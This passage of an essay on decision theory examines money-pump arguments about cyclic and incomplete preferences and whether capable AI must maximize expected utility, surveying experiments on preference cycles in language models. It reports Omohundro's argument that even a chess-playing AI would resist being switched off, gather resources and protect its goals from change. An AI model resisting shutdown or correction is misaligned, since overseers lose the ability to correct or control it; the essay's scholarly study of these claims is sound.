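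A defender of restraint can point out that the renter has to act against some preference anyway. If the agency offers her all three leases at once, she must sign one while preferring another. Thoma argues that once we accept this, it is no stranger to ask her to act against a preference during a series of choices. Gustafsson could reply that the situations differ, because she can follow her preference when choosing between only two apartments. Whether this difference matters depends on whether we should judge the choice by itself or as part of the series.

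The worry about sunk costs is weaker than it looks. In the pumps that work despite foresight, the renter can avoid the loss by refusing the first offer and then following her preferences. She ends up in C without paying anything. When she refuses, she can still keep A for free, so she isn't trying to recover something she has already lost.

Gustafsson anticipates this answer. He says the renter can predict that she won't keep A, since she will rationally follow her preferences later, so she should regard A as already lost. But she can predict this only if rationality requires her to follow her preferences later. Andreou denies that it does, and holds that the renter may keep A at the last choice, between A and B. In his reply, Gustafsson therefore assumes the point in dispute.

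Restraint has a drawback, because if the renter refuses to pay, she ends up in C, and she prefers A− to C. To get something she prefers to A−, she would have to show restraint again by turning down C for A or B. If she doubts that she will do that, paying $25 to avoid C may seem reasonable.

Restraint is also harder to defend once she has made too many trades. Suppose two renters with the same preferences are both in C, and the agency offers each of them A for a $25 fee. One of them gave up A earlier, and the other never had it. If we judge the whole series of trades, the first renter shouldn't pay, but the second may. Gustafsson would tell both to pay, and it is hard to explain to the first renter why her earlier trades should keep her from taking an apartment she prefers.

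Bales (2017), in *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, argues that when an agent is money-pumped, we should by default condemn her way of deciding rather than her preferences. If Bales is right, a defender of the money-pump argument has to show that no rational way of deciding would have saved the renter. Gustafsson's case against resolute choice is the most thorough attempt to show this, but it won't persuade someone who already judges choices as parts of a series.

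### Accepting a small loss

Someone could also keep her cyclic preferences and deny that a small loss is irrational. Tenenbaum takes this view of Larry, who can't decide whether he would rather be a professional footballer or a stay-at-home dad. He chooses football and spends $200 on a ball and a net. Ten minutes later he changes his mind, and he now needs a $200 DVD about being a stay-at-home dad. He could have had the same life and kept the $200 he spent on football. Tenenbaum grants that this looks foolish, but he doesn't think Larry has been irrational unless he changes his mind so often that he no longer has enough money.

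Larry can't rank the two careers, but his preferences aren't cyclic. Still, if we took the same attitude toward the renter, she could pay her $25 and keep her preferences. We would then have to give up principle P for series of choices, along with Gustafsson's premise that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.

Andreou thinks this standard is too low. If Larry's changes of mind take him from a good financial position to a merely satisfactory one, something has gone wrong even though he still has enough. He also has less of an excuse than someone with cyclic preferences, because he could have ended up with an option to which he preferred no other. In *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice*, Tenenbaum (2024) examines whether categorial appraisals can do what Andreou wants them to in the self-torturer's case.

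Tolerating small losses doesn't help with large ones. In the pump with a very long list of offers, the renter pays more than a million dollars at the first step. If that leaves her without enough to live on, the result also fails Tenenbaum's standard. She could have avoided it only by having different preferences or by acting against the ones she had.

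## What this means for the claim that capable AI must maximize expected utility

Some AI researchers expect that capable AI systems won't have cyclic preferences, because a system with such preferences could waste its resources trading around the cycle. They also make the stronger prediction that capable systems will behave as expected-utility maximizers.

An expected-utility maximizer gives each outcome a number, called its utility. To value a gamble, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to trade the agent's apple for a coin toss that gives it one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75, which is more than the apple, so the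 agent accepts.

### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument at a conference in 2008. In the transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources without getting anything it values in return.
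2. A self-improving AI will look for all such weaknesses in itself, including ones that nobody is exploiting yet, and it will have an incentive to remove them if doing so isn't too expensive.
3. So almost every sufficiently powerful AI will come to behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

His simplest example of a weakness is a preference for Memphis over New York, New York over Chicago, and Chicago over Memphis. Someone with these preferences will drive in circles, wasting time and energy.

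Omohundro concluded from this that even a robot built only to play chess would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. He thought it would also try to acquire resources, since they help with almost any goal.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues similarly, using the example of a money pump for someone with cyclic preferences among pizza toppings. He calls paying to go in a circle a "dominated strategy", because another strategy does strictly better. He presents the example as one of a large family of "coherence theorems", according to which an agent must be consistent in some way or else defeat its own purposes.

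### Predicting behavior without calling it irrational

Andreou asks whether cyclic preferences are irrational, whereas the coherence argument predicts that capable systems won't have them. That prediction could hold even if cyclic preferences are rational, because they might be too expensive for a system that trades constantly. It could also fail even if they are irrational, because they might persist when nobody exploits them.

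Andreou's charge of circularity does little to weaken Omohundro's prediction, which only requires capable systems to avoid plain losses, such as paying $25 for an apartment they could have kept for free. It doesn't require the premise that choosing a dispreferred alternative is irrational.

It still matters how we define a loss, as an online exchange about Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) shows. A commenter said it was unclear what a dominated strategy would be for an agent with intransitive preferences. This is a problem if "better" just means "preferred", because whichever apartment the renter gets, she prefers another. Thornley, a philosopher, answered that a strategy is dominated if its outcome is worse than another available outcome in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. This is very close to Andreou's principle P. Writers on AI don't seem to have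 taken up her paper, but P describes the kind of loss their prediction depends on.

An agent with the renter's preferences gets something it prefers at every trade, so it may see no reason to avoid these losses. Its developers probably would, and they could train it to stop losing money. But this training would penalize only the loss, and an agent can avoid the loss without giving up its cyclic preferences.

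### Refusing the trade that completes the pump

Suppose a software agent has the renter's preferences and also follows a rule that it never takes a worse version of something it could have had for free. It has apartment A and knows that it can trade A for B, then B for C, and finally C for A−. It reasons backward:

- At the third step it would refuse A−, because it could have kept A, so it would end up with C.
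- At the second step it would therefore trade B for C, which it prefers.
- At the first step, accepting B would lead to C. It prefers A to C, so it keeps A.

If the AI starts with B or C and faces the next three trades around the loop, it keeps the apartment it has for the same reason, so it never pays the fee. But if we offer it only two apartments at a time, it still chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

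This agent stays in whichever apartment it starts in, whereas an agent that ranked the three apartments would end up in its favorite wherever it started. That difference counts against the reply, which a defender of the coherence argument might make, that this agent is acyclic for all practical purposes. We could describe its behavior with a ranking if we treated "A after starting in A" and "A after starting in B" as different outcomes. However, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many kinds of behavior can trivially be described as maximizing utility, including that of an "agent" that does nothing. If such descriptions count, we learn very little about what an AI will do from the prediction that it will maximize utility.

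The better reply is that the rule has drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it could have had, and it sometimes has to refuse an option it prefers, as a renter who shows restraint does.

Removing the cycle has drawbacks too, because the agent would have to give up at least one of its three preferences and might then choose the wrong apartment by its present standards. Omohundro himself argues that AI systems will protect their goals from change for this kind of reason. A system that constantly trades with clever opponents might do best without cycles, but one that rarely meets anyone who tries to pump it might do better to keep its cycle and refuse the occasional trade, or even accept a small loss now and then.

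### From acyclic preferences to expected utility

Suppose that capable systems do lose their cycles. They still may not maximize expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The options here include gambles:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
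- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, then it likes x at least as much as z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers x to y, it also prefers a gamble between x and z to the same gamble with y in place of x.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then it prefers some gamble between x and z to y, and it prefers y to some other gamble between x and z.

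Acyclicity isn't on the list. It is weaker than transitivity, which can fail without a cycle. Thornley says Omohundro confused the two in a 2007 paper because he overlooked completeness.

The theorem also isn't about exploitation. Thornley finds the same kind of gap in each of the other results that writers on AI have called coherence theorems. Some don't deal with losses, some constrain only an agent's beliefs, and one assumes completeness and transitivity. He concludes that no theorem establishes what the first step of the coherence argument needs.

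The commenter responded by proving a small theorem. Suppose that for any two possible worlds, an agent has a price it would pay to move from one to the other, and that no series of moves brings it back to where it started after paying a positive total. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then someone would have to pay it to move from the third back to the first, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money.

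The proof is valid, but as Thornley replied, it only rules out cycles. It also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. The commenter thought it unfair to call the earlier claims false just for leaving an assumption unstated, as people usually do when they put mathematics into English. Thornley and the commenter ended up agreeing on most of the substance, including that theorems like these can't establish that AI is dangerous. That also requires an argument that AI systems will pursue goals, and the commenter thinks there are plausible ones.

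Gustafsson has tried to supply the missing steps with a money-pump argument for each axiom. His argument for completeness assumes none of the other axioms, but his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity. He offers only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity, and it assumes the other three axioms. The arguments for the other axioms therefore fail if the argument for completeness does.

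### Agents that lack a preference

Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with an agent that is choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither after the dollar is added, it has what he calls a preferential gap.

A preferential gap can lead to a loss. Suppose the agent has the egg and can trade it for the album, and can then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither trade goes against its preferences, so it might make both and lose the dollar, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley suggests a policy where the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once the agent has given up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

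If the agent knows what offers are coming and reasons backward, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers X to Y, so the policy rules out Y. Taking Z would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. It would have known that both remaining options were worse than X, so it would have taken X.

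This proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, so it doesn't apply to the apartment agent, which sometimes has to refuse an option it prefers. Incomplete preferences are therefore easier to defend than cyclic ones. Sami Petersen formalized the idea in 2023, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that his rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

One could object that the agent's preferences will gradually become complete anyway. After choosing the album over the egg, it refuses a slightly worse egg, just as it would if it preferred the album. As it turns down more options, it may come to behave like an agent with a full ranking. But it would first have to face a very wide range of choices, which might take a long time or never happen.

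A stronger objection is that real agents seldom know what offers are coming. Suppose the agent could trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If it doesn't foresee the second trade, it may keep the egg and miss the dollar. A training process that often included these trades would favor agents that prefer the album. But if the agent faced the reverse case just as often, where choosing the egg leads to the album plus a dollar, neither preference would help it on average. Training might well give an agent complete preferences, but this depends on which offers are common.

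### Whether maximizing is worth the cost

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the argument that AI systems will maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarize his view, maximizing can have considerable drawbacks and brings only limited benefits. They add that the maximizing choice is often too hard to compute. For a large class of utility functions, no practical method can find choices that satisfy the axioms, so an agent has to approximate.

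Yudkowsky acknowledged that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But he suggested that a powerful AI's remaining mistakes might be too subtle for people to notice, so we may as well treat it as consistent. This is reasonable advice for dealing with a system much smarter than we are, but it doesn't apply to systems whose inconsistencies we can find by asking simple questions.

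### Cycles in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers then calculated how likely each model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes were to form a cycle. Larger models had fewer cycles, and the probability for the largest was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers.

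Other tasks produce more cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to start work on whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, mostly from Quora, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some models strongly favored whichever option appeared in a particular position, which can itself create cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for a set of workplace tasks, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models because those models' choices are inconsistent whatever the cause. That makes sense if we are worried about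 exploitation, since an exploiter could choose the order of the options.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less consistency. They gave five models pairs of short stories about violations of seven moral principles and asked which violation was worse. A single ranking of the principles fit the model's more likely answers in 36 of 60 sets of comparisons. The model gave each of those answers at least 90% of the time in only 8 sets. Swapping the order of the stories changed the ranking, or where it failed to fit the answers, in 26 of 30 cases.

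These results are closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues than they appear. Seven principles form 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one group rules out a consistent ranking of all seven. If cycles occurred independently, a rate of about 1.5% per group would leave 40% of the sets without a consistent ranking.

Averaging can also hide cycles. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For at least three of them, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, which may partly explain their low rate of cycles. But Wasson and colleagues didn't let the models reason before answering, and reasoning might have made them more consistent.

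In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to compare the same items. When one model had to decide whom a runaway car should kill, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' answers better than one ranking did, which suggests that the cycles aren't just random error around one ranking. A group of voters can produce a cycle in a similar way, even if each voter's ranking is consistent. The models were also inconsistent when they compared the populations of cities. Those questions have right answers, so some cycles probably come from poor judgment and are weak evidence of what a model values.

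None of these experiments can show whether a model has a preferential gap, because the model must always pick an option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the human choices that developers use to train AI. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but it would be better to improve one option slightly and test whether the model then reliably chooses it.

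The decline in cyclic preferences fits Omohundro's prediction, but it doesn't show that models lose them because they are costly. More capable models may simply understand the questions better. The experiments also didn't include a series of trades that ended in a fee. Offering such a series to a model known to have cyclic preferences would show whether it pays the fee or has learned to refuse.
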